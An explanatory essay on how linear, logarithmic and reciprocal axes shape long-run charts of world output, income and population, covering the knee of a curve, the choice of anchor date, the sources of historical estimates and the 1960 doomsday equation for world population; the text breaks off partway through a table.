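# Linear and logarithmic axes in long-run growth charts, and whether the present is exceptional

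## How linear and logarithmic axes show growth

Long-run growth charts plot some measure of human activity, usually world population, economic output or computing power, over centuries or millennia. Writers on economic history and the future of technology often use them to argue that the present is an exceptional time. How exceptional it looks depends partly on the data and partly on the choice of axes, the first and last dates plotted and, if the time axis is logarithmic, the date from which time is measured.

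A hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and grows 2% a year doubles every 35 years and reaches about 380 after 300 years. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. The quantity stays below a tenth of its final height for more than 180 years, reaches half of it around year 265, and climbs the other half in the last 35 years, so the chart appears to show a long quiet era followed by a spike. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes the same space as the step from 10 to 100. The same numbers form a straight line because the growth rate is constant, with every tenfold increase taking 116 years.

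### Chart types

A linear chart has two linear axes. A semi-log chart has a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis. On a log-log chart, both axes are logarithmic, and time is shown as the number of years before a chosen date, called the anchor date.

The slope of a line on a linear chart shows the amount added per year, while on a semi-log chart it shows the percentage growth rate. A steeper line on a semi-log chart therefore always means faster proportional growth, whether the quantity is small or large. The ancient "iron revolution" shows how much the two measures can differ. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the world economy then grew extremely fast by the standard of all earlier epochs, yet it added less than $10 billion of output per century. When that paper appeared, world output was rising by $10 billion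 every three days on average. On a linear chart tall enough to include present output, the iron revolution's growth is too small to see, but a semi-log chart can show it. The linear chart is still better for questions about amounts, such as how much more the world produces each year.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten gives the examples of a bank account growing 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computers double in speed and capacity every 18 months, or grow about 60% a year. Both are straight lines on a semi-log chart, nearly flat for the bank account and steep for Moore's Law. He argues that exponential growth is common in nature and society and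 does not by itself make a quantity special, though he found the size of the growth rate for computers remarkable.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so the line on a semi-log chart bends upward. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) plotted the logarithms of world population (from year 0 to 1970) and world output (up to 2000) against time on a linear axis. Both curves bent strongly upward. Felten had written that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows this way. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The evidence on long-run totals supports Christiano, who granted that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950.

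One equation covers most of these cases. It makes the growth rate depend on the size y already reached:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant and B is the scale effect. If B is zero, the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is −1, the quantity gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. If B is above zero, a larger quantity grows at a faster percentage rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of long-run world output, found that when the economy doubled in size, the amount added per year rose by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or roughly 2.8 to 3.4, which corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75. Under exponential growth, the factor would have been 2.

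With B above zero the solution is a hyperbola. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it as

y = [s × B × (t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the current date and t_c is the singular date, at which y becomes infinite. All that changes on the right-hand side is the time left. When B is one half, for instance, y quadruples each time the remaining years halve, and the growth rate is 2 divided by the years left: 0.2% a year a thousand years before the singular date, 2% a century before it and 20% a decade before it.

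Superexponential growth does not have to reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the counterexample of a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own logarithm. It grows as a double exponential, squaring itself in each fixed period, so it goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100,000,000. The growth rate rises without limit, yet the quantity is finite at every date. An upward bend on a semi-log chart therefore rules out a constant growth rate but leaves open whether there is a singularity. Ord, a philosopher, traces the common belief that there must be one to the equation above, which produces a singularity whenever B is greater than zero. Two economic models of the same history differ on this point. According to Roodman, Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology yields double exponentials, while Michael Kremer's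 1993 reworking of it makes a singularity possible again.

| Growth | Percentage growth rate | Straight line on |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | falls as the quantity gets larger | a linear chart |
| Exponential | constant | a semi-log chart |
| Double exponential | rises with the logarithm of the quantity | none of the three charts |
| Hyperbolic | rises in inverse proportion to the years left | a log-log chart with its anchor at the singular date |

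### The anchor date

A logarithmic time axis gives the same width to each tenfold reduction in the time before an anchor date, so the span from 1,000 to 100 years before it is as wide as the span from 100 to 10, from 10 to 1, or from one year to a tenth of a year. These steps continue without end, so the anchor date lies infinitely far along the axis. Dates at or after the anchor cannot appear on the chart, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. The person drawing the chart must therefore choose an anchor later than the last observation, and the data do not determine which one. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the essay that accompanies the technical paper, Roodman (2020) counts back from 2047, the singular date produced by a fitted model. Other authors count back from the present.

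The choice of anchor year can greatly change how wide a period looks. With the anchor at 2050, the century from 1920 to 2020 runs from 130 to 30 years before it and takes up 0.64 of a tenfold step. With the anchor at 2025, the same century runs from 105 to 5 years before it and takes up 1.3 steps, twice the width. The ten thousand years from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE take up about 0.77 of a step in both cases, so they look wider than the century from 1920 to 2020 on the first chart and much narrower on the second.

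The slope on a log-log chart is the growth rate multiplied by the number of years left until the anchor date. Steady 2% growth has a slope of 20 a thousand years before the anchor, 2 at a hundred years and 0.2 at ten, so it looks as if it is levelling off. A straight line requires the growth rate to double whenever the remaining time halves. Even a true hyperbola is straight only if the anchor is the date of its singularity. With an earlier anchor it flattens towards the right, and with a later one it turns vertical before reaching the anchor. This dependence on the anchor is a reason for caution about extending these lines into the future. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls such extrapolation invalid on any chart without a linear time axis (Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*).

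### Why an exponential has no special date

Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at rate k, and compare its value at time t with its value T years later:

e^(k(t + T)) = e^(kT) × e^(kt)

The value at t + T is the value at t multiplied by e^(kT), a factor that is the same for every t. Moving the curve T years along the time axis therefore has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. In the 2% series, a shift of 35 years doubles every value, so a linear chart of years 35 to 335, with its vertical scale doubled, looks identical to the chart of years 0 to 300. The apparent turn from flat to steep moves with the end of the chart. Patel (2005) pointed this out about Kurzweil's use of the turn in *Singularity is near*, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in an essay that Veneer Magazine reprinted.

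Patel called exponential curves "scale-free", but a reader, Keith Duggar, pointed out that they have a built-in scale, their doubling time. An exponential still has no characteristic date, because its doubling time is the same throughout.

A hyperbola has a singular date, at which it goes to infinity. Shifting the curve along the time axis shifts that date too, and no relabelling of the vertical axis can undo the shift. Someone who knew the curve exactly could work out from the growth rate alone how many years remained until that date.

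### Three meanings of "exceptional"

The claim that the present is exceptional can refer to the current level of the charted quantity, its growth rate or its place on a longer trend, and each version of the claim needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that the present level is the highest so far. This is true at every date in a series that only rises. The 2% series, for example, sets a record in each of its 300 years. Such records can matter a great deal in practice, for instance if people are drawing on a fixed resource, but they don't distinguish one moment of a rising series from another.

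The slope of a semi-log chart shows the growth rate, and by that measure the present is not always exceptional. World population is larger than ever, but according to Roodman its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. That decline is very hard to see on a linear chart, because even the slower rate, applied to a large population, adds tens of millions of people a year.

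Judging whether the present has a special place on the trend requires a fitted curve or an outside limit as well as the series itself. With a fitted curve, the analyst can check whether the present lies near the curve's singular date, or above or below the path it predicts. AI Impacts found that modern growth rates are exceptional, radically higher than those before the industrial revolution, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend of acceleration. Such conclusions depend largely on which curve the analyst fits. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same kind of data with three successive exponential modes. In that model, the special dates are the transitions between modes, and there is no singular date.

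Ord notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling set by some outside limit. In the simplest version, the growth rate is k × (1 − y/K), where y is the quantity, k is its original growth rate and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, so noisy data would look exponential. The curve shows almost no sign of K until growth has visibly slowed, so evidence about K has to come from physics, biology or economics. Ord applies the same reasoning to hyperbolas, noting that a hyperbola can fit a large range of growth well, and better than an exponential, yet still fail before the date at which it goes to infinity.

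### Where the long series come from

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. Recent figures are based on national accounts, the official statistics of each country's output. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* combines such figures from the World Bank, the OECD, the IMF and Eurostat with two databases of historical estimates, and runs from year 1 to 2025. The historical estimates build on the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose *The World Economy* estimated world output for the past 2,000 years. Before 1820, its world totals cover only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700.

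In 1998, the economist Brad De Long extended the series back to one million BCE. His method, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), multiplies Kremer's population figures by income per head. He used Maddison's incomes from 1820 onward. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, and De Long used this correlation to infer incomes before 1820 from population growth. He also multiplied the rise in income since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, and published a second version without this adjustment.

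Roodman drops both steps and starts from a subsistence income. He assumes that the about 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE each lived on $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, which gives a GWP of $1.6 billion. He also assumes that income rose in proportion with population, on a logarithmic scale, between that date and Maddison's first estimates. The near-flat line of ancient income per head on many charts is therefore largely an assumption.

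The population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admit to guesswork for the earlier periods. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for his estimates before 1500. It found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, Maddison's and De Long's. Charts by different authors therefore agree about the ancient world partly because they share sources. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison in Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don’t Know How Good We Have It*, which places ancient Romans between today's average Malawian and average Madagascan.

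Gaps between observations also affect growth rates. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. A growth rate over 5,000 years is an average in which a century of rapid growth followed by a collapse doesn't show, so the series compares short-term modern rates with long-term ancient averages. Even so, these averages limit how much rapid growth could have occurred without being reversed. Equitable Growth gives De Long's figure of 0.07% a year for population growth from 5000 BCE to 1345, about an 85-fold rise. At 1% a year, the population would have grown that much in about 450 years, so growth at modern rates was either rare or soon reversed over those six millennia.

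## The hockey-stick chart of income per person

A hockey-stick chart shows average income staying almost flat for centuries and then turning sharply upward. CORE Econ's *The capitalist revolution*, the first unit of a free economics textbook, opens with such a chart of GDP per person in Britain, Japan, Italy, China and India from 1000 to 2018. GDP per person, a country's annual output divided by its population and adjusted for prices, is an estimate of average income. The textbook plots the data once on a linear axis and once on a logarithmic axis, which it calls a ratio scale.

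### The same incomes on two scales

On the linear chart, whose axis runs from zero to $40,000, all five lines stay below $3,000 until the eighteenth century. Britain's line then climbs to about $38,000 in 2018. The others turn upward later and reach roughly $39,000 in Japan, $34,000 in Italy, $13,000 in China and $7,000 in India. These levels are easy to compare, but changes at low incomes are hard to see, because a doubling of British income from $2,000 to $4,000 raises the line by only a twentieth of the chart's height.

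On the ratio scale, which runs from $250 to $64,000, each doubling of income takes up an eighth of the height. This makes differences between countries visible at low incomes. In the second half of the seventeenth century, income was about $2,000 in Britain and Italy and about $1,200 in Japan, China and India. CORE dates the start of British growth to around 1650 and finds the kink in Britain's line less abrupt than those elsewhere. Japan's kink is sharper and comes around 1870. In China and India the kink comes after 1950, following a long fall in incomes. China had once been richer than Britain, but by the middle of the twentieth century its income per person was a fourteenth of Britain's.

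The linear chart is a poor guide to when growth began, because income that starts near the bottom of the chart has to double several times before its rise is easy to see. The first edition's description of the linear chart puts Britain's take-off in the eighteenth century, while the description in the updated version, CORE Econ's *History's hockey stick*, puts it in the early 1800s. But both editions date the start of growth to around 1650 in their explanations.

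The flat part of each line is also based on few observations. For China before 1300, for example, the updated chart has estimates only for 1000, 1090 and 1120, and it connects them with straight lines.

### Linear charts in arguments about the present

Maddison plotted his estimates of world output on a logarithmic axis. Stuhldreher (2013), in *Your WTF chart of the day*, redrew them on a linear axis, from the year 0 to 1998. He felt that the original did not convey the "sheer mind-blowing magnitude" of growth after 1820. He chose total output over income per person because dividing by population would have reduced the dramatic effect. Maddison estimated that over the past millennium income per person rose 13-fold and population 22-fold, so world output rose nearly 300-fold. On a linear chart of that period, income per person therefore starts at a thirteenth of its final height, and total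 output at about a three-hundredth.

In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that might surpass human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also plots world output on a linear scale, with one panel covering 10,000 years and another starting in 1700. In the caption, he describes the long view as a flat line along the bottom that suddenly spikes, and says that even the most recent 10,000 years look essentially like a single right angle. In the shorter panel, the curve rises perceptibly above zero only in the past 100 years or so. Bostrom states in the caption that the scale is linear, so a careful reader can allow for it.

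Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014), in *The Second Machine Age*, plot world population together with an index of social development by the historian Ian Morris. The index measures a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. Their caption reads "Numerically Speaking, Most of Human History Is Boring", and they argue that the Industrial Revolution "bent the curve of human history like nothing before or since". According to an article in the magazine *Policy Options*, they go on to argue that steam power began a first machine age by overcoming the limits of muscle, and that computers are now beginning a second by doing the same for mental power.

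Brynjolfsson and McAfee claim that the growth rate changed, but a linear chart is weak evidence for this. They also note that the two lines in their chart are nearly identical, but any two series that grow mostly at the end will look alike on linear axes, however differently they behaved in the preceding millennia.

### Where the knee falls

The knee of a linear chart is the place where the line appears to turn from flat to steep. One way to make this precise is to look for the point where the line, as drawn, rises at 45 degrees. Suppose income grows at a constant rate r, and a square chart covers the last T years, with a vertical axis that runs from zero to the final income. At a point u years before the end, income is e^(−ru) times its final value, and the slope on the page is

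slope = r × T × e^(−ru)

Setting the slope to 1 gives the position of the knee:

u = ln(rT) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The calendar date on which the chart ends appears nowhere in the result. At 2% a year over 300 years, rT is 6 and the knee falls about 90 years before the end, when income is a sixth of its final value. A chart ending in 2000 has its knee around 1910, and a chart of the same growth ending in 1800 has its knee around 1710. (If rT is below 1, the line is steeper than 45 degrees nowhere and the chart has no knee in this sense.)

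The length of the chart matters a good deal, as the results for steady 2% growth show.

| Years covered | Years from knee to end | Share of the chart's width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 265 | 3% |

Extending the chart further into the past sharpens the knee and moves it towards the right-hand edge. Over 10,000 years, even perfectly steady growth would look like a right angle. The knee's position also depends on the chart's proportions. On a chart twice as wide as it is tall, the knee of the 300-year series falls 55 years before the end instead of 90.

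If a reader can just make out a line at a twentieth of the chart's height, a quantity growing 3% a year crosses that level about 100 years before the end of the chart, whatever the end date. A line that lifts off the axis only in the last century is therefore compatible with constant growth throughout, and Bostrom's shorter panel is not enough by itself to rule that out.

Several writers made the point without the formula. Patel, objecting to Kurzweil's knee, quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who said that replotting the curve five years later moves the perceived knee forward five years. This is exactly right if the new chart covers the same number of years. If the chart keeps its starting date and grows from 300 to 305 years, the knee moves forward a little over four years.

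In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, criticised Kurzweil's claim that technology is now at the knee of its growth curve. He drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 on the first chart to time 7 on the last. He noted that an S-curve, unlike an exponential, has a ceiling and a midpoint to serve as reference points.

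One of Patel's readers defended the term, suggesting that the knee marks the time when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. Such a threshold can be real, but it has to be set by something other than the curve, and observers may disagree widely about where it lies. Modis placed the knee of world population in 1950, at 28% of its expected ceiling, but noted that some historians date the population explosion to the middle of the seventeenth century, which would put the knee at 8%. In 2006 he concluded from data on population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip that knees occur at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. When Modis (2012) re-examined the same three cases in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he got a range of 7% to 13%.

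CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* also uses the term "hockey stick" for growth in South Korea, China and India between 1960 and 2022, though this period takes up only the last 6% of the thousand-year chart's width. On the ratio scale, all three countries show sustained growth, and China's line steepens after its reforms began in the late 1970s and again after it joined the World Trade Organization around 2001. This steepening is evidence of faster growth, unlike the bend on a linear chart, which constant growth would also produce.

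### The change of slope that remains

The formula for the knee assumes a constant growth rate, but income per person has not grown at a constant rate. By Maddison's estimates, average world income did not rise in the first millennium. From 1000 to 1820 it rose by about 50%, or 0.05% a year, a doubling time of 1,400 years. Most of the growth in output over that period supported a fourfold increase in population. Income per person rose 13-fold over the whole second millennium, so it rose almost ninefold after 1820, or about 1.2% a year, a doubling time of less than 60 years. On a semi-log chart, the line is therefore about 25 times steeper after 1820 than before it. Changing the chart's end date or the height of its axis does not remove this difference.

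Early incomes are partly guesswork, but a similar conclusion follows without them. British income rose from about $2,000 in the late seventeenth century to $38,000 in 2018, an average of almost 0.9% a year. If it had grown at that rate since 1000, the average person then would have lived on about $6 a year, which is impossible. Even starting from $400, the subsistence level that Roodman assumes for 10,000 BCE, income could have grown by an average of at most 0.24% a year between 1000 and the late seventeenth century. Roodman's figure is in 1990 dollars, which bought more than the 2011 dollars in CORE's chart, so the real limit is lower. The growth rate of British income must therefore have increased at some time in the past millennium, even if the estimates for the Middle Ages are badly wrong.

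This argument doesn't show how suddenly growth increased. The semi-log chart suggests that the change was fairly gradual in Britain and sharper in Japan and, later, in China. CORE adds that in some countries the line has not yet turned upward. A single take-off date for the world therefore averages over events spread across three centuries.

Semi-log charts can also hide changes, especially slow ones. Modis complained that Kurzweil had drawn a wide straight band through American GDP on a logarithmic axis and treated the data as exponential, although they curved gently below a straight line. Modis compared the fits using chi-square, which measures the distance between a curve and the data, and got 1,112 for an S-curve and 3,250 for an exponential, where lower is better. An S-curve should fit somewhat better anyway, because it has an extra adjustable quantity, its ceiling. But Modis is still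 right that a high correlation with a straight line is a weak test of whether growth has been constant.

Sources also disagree about what the change of slope means. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) discusses a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity that rises gradually until about 1750 and then almost vertically. He accepts the shape but attributes it to the spread of capitalism, arguing that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. CORE also gives capitalism a central role, but says that both better technology and specialisation raised the amount a person could produce in a day. Income per person reflects both, so a chart of it cannot separate their effects.

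### Nielsen's case against a take-off

Ron Nielsen, of Griffith University in Australia, denies that there was any take-off to explain. Nielsen (2016), in *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, attacks the unified growth theory of the economist Oded Galor, in which economies escape from long stagnation at around 1750 in developed regions and around 1900 in less developed ones. Nielsen uses the same Maddison data as Galor. He finds that world output and world population each followed a hyperbola of the form

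y = 1 / (a − kt)

where t is the date and a and k are constants. He concludes that the growth rate of income per person rose steadily, with no "sudden spurt", and that the Industrial Revolution did nothing to change the trajectory.

Nielsen prefers to plot reciprocals. If y follows this hyperbola, then 1/y equals a − kt, which is a straight line falling towards zero. Because the line has no corner, he argues that it is a mistake to divide the history into a stagnant part and a growing part. Income per person is the ratio of his two hyperbolas. Its reciprocal is not quite straight, but it also falls without a corner.

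A reciprocal axis gives most of its space to low incomes. If it starts at $1,000, the rise to $2,000 takes up half the height of the chart, the rise from $2,000 to $4,000 a quarter, and the rise from $4,000 to $8,000 an eighth. Everything above $16,000, including most of the recent history of rich countries, fits into the last sixteenth. The chart therefore gives far more space to the period with the worst estimates than to the period with the best.

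On a chart of the reciprocal of income per person, the steepness of the line is the growth rate divided by income. Growth of 2% a year at an income of $16,000 looks as steep as growth of 0.125% at $1,000, so a sixteenfold increase in the growth rate doesn't show if income has also risen sixteenfold. This makes the chart a poor way to judge how much growth has changed. It is still a fair test of the simple account in which income was constant and then began to grow, because a level line would turn downward when growth began.

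To study growth rates, Nielsen recommends taking their reciprocals as well, which exaggerates the effect. A growth rate of 0.01% a year becomes 10,000, a rate of 0.1% becomes 1,000 and a rate of 2% becomes 50. On an axis from zero to 10,000, the increase from 0.1% to 2% takes up less than a tenth of the height, while a tiny error in a medieval growth rate can move a point halfway up the chart.

Nielsen's mathematical argument also has a gap. He reasons that because the growth rate of income per person increased monotonically, meaning that it never fell, it cannot contain a sudden spurt. But a growth rate that stays at 0.05% until 1820 and then jumps to 1.2% never falls either. He also argues that if the growth rates of output and population both rise, the difference between them, which is the growth rate of income per person, must rise as well. This is true of his two fitted curves but false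 in general. If output growth rises from 1% to 2% while population growth rises from zero to 1.5%, the growth of income per person falls from 1% to 0.5%.

The fitted curves themselves imply an enormous rise in the growth rate of income per person. A hyperbola of this kind has a growth rate of 1 divided by the number of years left until the date when it becomes infinite. Nielsen's constants put that date at 1979 for output and about 2045 for population. Subtracting population growth from output growth gives growth in income per person of 0.006% a year in 1000, 0.1% in 1750, 0.6% in 1900 and 2.4% in 1950. Nielsen accepts that growth was slow for a long time and much faster later, and attributes this to the natural properties of hyperbolic growth. He therefore disagrees with the usual account about whether the change was abrupt and needs its own explanation. The output curve becomes infinite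 37 years before he published the paper, so actual output must have diverged from it by then.

Maddison's world totals can hardly settle whether the change was abrupt. They include 1700 and 1820 but no year in between, and Nielsen calculated his growth rates by interpolating between the available dates. A jump in the 1760s and a slow rise through the century would give the same two observations. The same objection applies to Galor's "spurt" when it rests on these totals alone. A world total can also rise smoothly even if every country has a sharp kink, if the kinks come at different dates, as they do in CORE's chart.

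Nielsen's warning against reading a slow stretch of a curve as stagnation is better supported, because a single hyperbolic process can generate both the slow and the fast part. But a good fit does not identify the process, and Nielsen says the mechanism has yet to be explained. If growth was already accelerating, staying on the same curve required faster and faster improvement, which the inventions of the Industrial Revolution may have supplied. His longer population series also needs two hyperbolas, with a transition between about 500 BCE and 500 CE, so even on his account no single curve covers all of history. CORE's updated textbook, which draws on research published as late as 2022, still teaches that living standards did not grow in any sustained way for much of history.

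### The share of all output made in one decade

In June 2011 *The Economist* published a chart that weighted the past two millennia by population and by output instead of counting every year equally. Perry (2011), in *2,000 Yrs. in One Chart*, reproduced it with the magazine's explanation. When years are weighted by population, the twentieth century contains over 28% of all history since the birth of Christ, and the first ten years of the twenty-first count for more than the entire seventeenth. Output is even more concentrated in recent years, with over 23% of all goods and services since 1 AD produced between 2001 and 2010.

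This share is the area under the last ten years of a linear chart of world output, divided by the area under the whole curve. For a quantity that has grown at a constant rate g for a long time, the last D years hold the following share of everything produced so far:

share = 1 − e^(−gD)

Once output has grown by 2.6% a year for a couple of centuries, the output from before that growth began is too small to matter, and each new decade accounts for about 23% of the total up to that point. This share again does not depend on the date, so a magazine in a world of steady 2.6% growth could have printed the same figure in 1910 or 1810. By itself, the figure shows that recent output has been growing at a normal modern rate and does not show that 2001 to 2010 was exceptional.

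Comparing several periods is more informative. If output had always grown at 2.6%, the twentieth century would account for 71% of the total up to 2010, and all earlier centuries for only 6%. In *The Economist*'s figures, the twentieth century accounts for 55% and earlier centuries for about 22%. The earlier share is larger than it would be under constant growth because the economy grew much more slowly then.

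Maddison's estimates lead to the same conclusion. World output grew by about a sixth in the first millennium and roughly sixfold between 1000 and 1820. If growth was steady within each period, the decade ending in 1820 accounted for only about 2% of all output since 1 AD. The increase from 2% to 23% reflects a real rise in the world economy's growth rate, which a reader could not infer from the 23% alone.

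## World population and the doomsday equation of 1960

Nielsen's hyperbola for world population had a famous predecessor, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in November 1960, with a chart of the past 2,000 years. Two months earlier, the ecologist Edward Deevey had published a chart of a million years of population growth in *Scientific American*. Both charts had log-log axes. Deevey's shows three surges, with time counted back from the present. The Illinois group's chart shows a single straight line because they counted time back from 13 November 2026, the date when their fitted curve reaches infinity.

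### Deevey's three surges

On a linear chart of the past million years, farming falls within the last 1% of the width and factories within the last 0.03%, so nearly all growth appears as one spike at the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic time axis running from a million years ago to ten years ago, the last 10,000 years take up three of the five tenfold steps. Deevey (1960) used logarithmic axes in *The human population*, and the spike became three surges, which he attributed to toolmaking, farming and industry. Industrial growth then looks like the third event of its kind. The Lawrence Hall of Science also describes three surges in *The History of Human Population Growth*, beginning with fire and tools, but warns that there is very little evidence about ancient population.

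An anchor at the present also makes recent growth look slow, because a given growth rate produces a gentler slope the closer it is to the anchor. Growth of 0.0003% a year has a slope of 1.5 half a million years before the anchor, while growth of 2% a year has a slope of only 0.2 ten years before it. The fastest population growth in history could therefore look like a plateau on a chart drawn in 1960.

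The evidence for the toolmaking surge rests on very few numbers. According to Hanson (2000), Kremer and De Long both used Deevey's estimates for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE. Those estimates never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Deevey cited no other sources for them.

### From cooperation to a hyperbola

Von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Biologists commonly assume that a population's growth rate falls as it grows, because its members compete for limited food. The resulting S-curve had fitted the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. In their view, a larger coalition is better at overcoming hazards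 and improving living conditions, so the growth rate rises with population.

In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

growth rate of N = a × N

Here a is a constant. Multiplying by N gives the number of people added per year:

dN/dt = a × N²

The next step is to look at 1/N. The earth's land area divided by N is the land available per person, so 1/N measures how much room each person has. When N rises by a small amount dN, 1/N falls by dN/N². Its yearly change is therefore

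d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × a × N² = −a

The N² cancels, so the room per person shrinks by the same amount every year, however many people there are. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero on a definite date, t_c:

1/N = a × (t_c − t)

Turning both sides upside down gives the hyperbola:

N = 1 / [a × (t_c − t)]

Each doubling of the population takes half the time remaining before t_c, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. The 1960 paper said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

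They used a slightly more general equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k) and the data determine k. The solution is then a constant divided by (t_c − t)^k. Their argument about coalitions is a reason for the growth rate to rise with population, but it doesn't imply a power law. If the growth rate had risen only with the logarithm of N, the population would have followed Ord's double exponential, which has no singular date. The doomsday thus depended on the power law, which they had introduced as a tentative assumption.

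### The fitted equation

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from roughly the time of Christ to the 1950s, some of them from almanacs and encyclopaedias. They then used least squares, a method that minimises the squared distances between a curve and the data, to find all three constants at once:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The data typically deviated from this curve by about 7%. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a scale effect B of 1.01, so the growth rate roughly doubles when the population doubles. The fraction 0.87 of a year points to mid-November, but the stated uncertainty was 5.5 years either way, a range from 2021 to 2032. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was also von Foerster's birthday, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a suggestion that the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke.

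The data lie close to a straight line on the 1960 paper's log-log chart. The paper points out that this happens only if the anchor date is right. But the date was chosen by least squares to give the best fit, so the straight line was not independent evidence for it.

Later estimates also fit the early part of the line less well. The equation gives about 95 million people in year 1, while the McEvedy and Jones atlas of 1978 gives about 170 million. This gap would span a quarter of a tenfold step on the chart. The gap is consistent with Nielsen's finding that fitting the long population series requires two hyperbolas.

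The paper gave two reasons to trust its extrapolation. The first was that, by its calculation, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Predictions would be expected to improve in this way if population had followed the curve until 1958, but the improvement doesn't show that population would continue to follow it. The second reason was that the extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last observation.

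That 4% is measured on a linear time axis that starts at the birth of Christ. On the curve, population rises 28-fold between year 1 and 1958, then 66-fold between 1958 and one year before doomsday. On the paper's logarithmic axes, which make the curve a straight line, the forecast extends further than the data. Along the time axis, the data cover about 1.5 tenfold steps, the stretch from 1958 to one year before doomsday covers 1.8, and the last year adds infinitely many more.

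The margin of 5.5 years covered only uncertainty about the constants, not the possibility that population would stop following the same kind of curve, which is how the forecast eventually failed.

### Reactions to the paper

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster was predicting humanity's extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations". Historians are less sure that he was serious. According to MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the paper became "something of a sensation", partly because it was so absurd. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern leaves open whether the paper was a warning, a satire of population fears or a mathematical trick. In a first draft of the paper, humanity was to "choke" to death. Von Foerster defended the mathematics against critics in the letters pages of *Science* and never wrote about human population again.

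The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports an objection that holds whatever his intentions were, which is that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby. On the curve, the doubling time falls below nine months in May 2025. In practice the curve was bound to fail much earlier, since it requires growth of 4% a year by 2002, a rate that few countries have ever sustained through births alone. Such a physical limit shows that the singularity is impossible, but it does not show when the data will leave the curve.

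The doomsday equation remained close to the actual population for more than thirty years, although Harold Dorn had written in *Science* in 1962 that the prediction would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. Textbooks on ecology, genetics and demography cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value.

### When population left the curve

The formula's values for four years can be compared with UN estimates of the actual population. (The formula gives the population on 1 January, while the UN figures are for the middle of the year.)

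| Year | Doomsday equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

Even in 2000 the equation was only about 12% too high. Time's *The Numbers Game* (1960) reported that UN experts expected a population of between 6 and 7 billion within 40 years, and the equation's figure for 2000 also fell in that range. Someone checking in 2000 could have counted both forecasts as successes, although the doomsday equation was about to go badly wrong.

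The data diverged from the curve much earlier in growth rate, which is the slope on a semi-log chart, than in total population. On a chart of 1/N, drawn here as hectares of land per person, the slope is the decline in land per person each decade. The hectares in the table are based on the 1960 paper's land area of 52.7 million square miles.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve | Actual fall in land per person | Fall on the curve |
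|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.83 ha | 0.72 ha |
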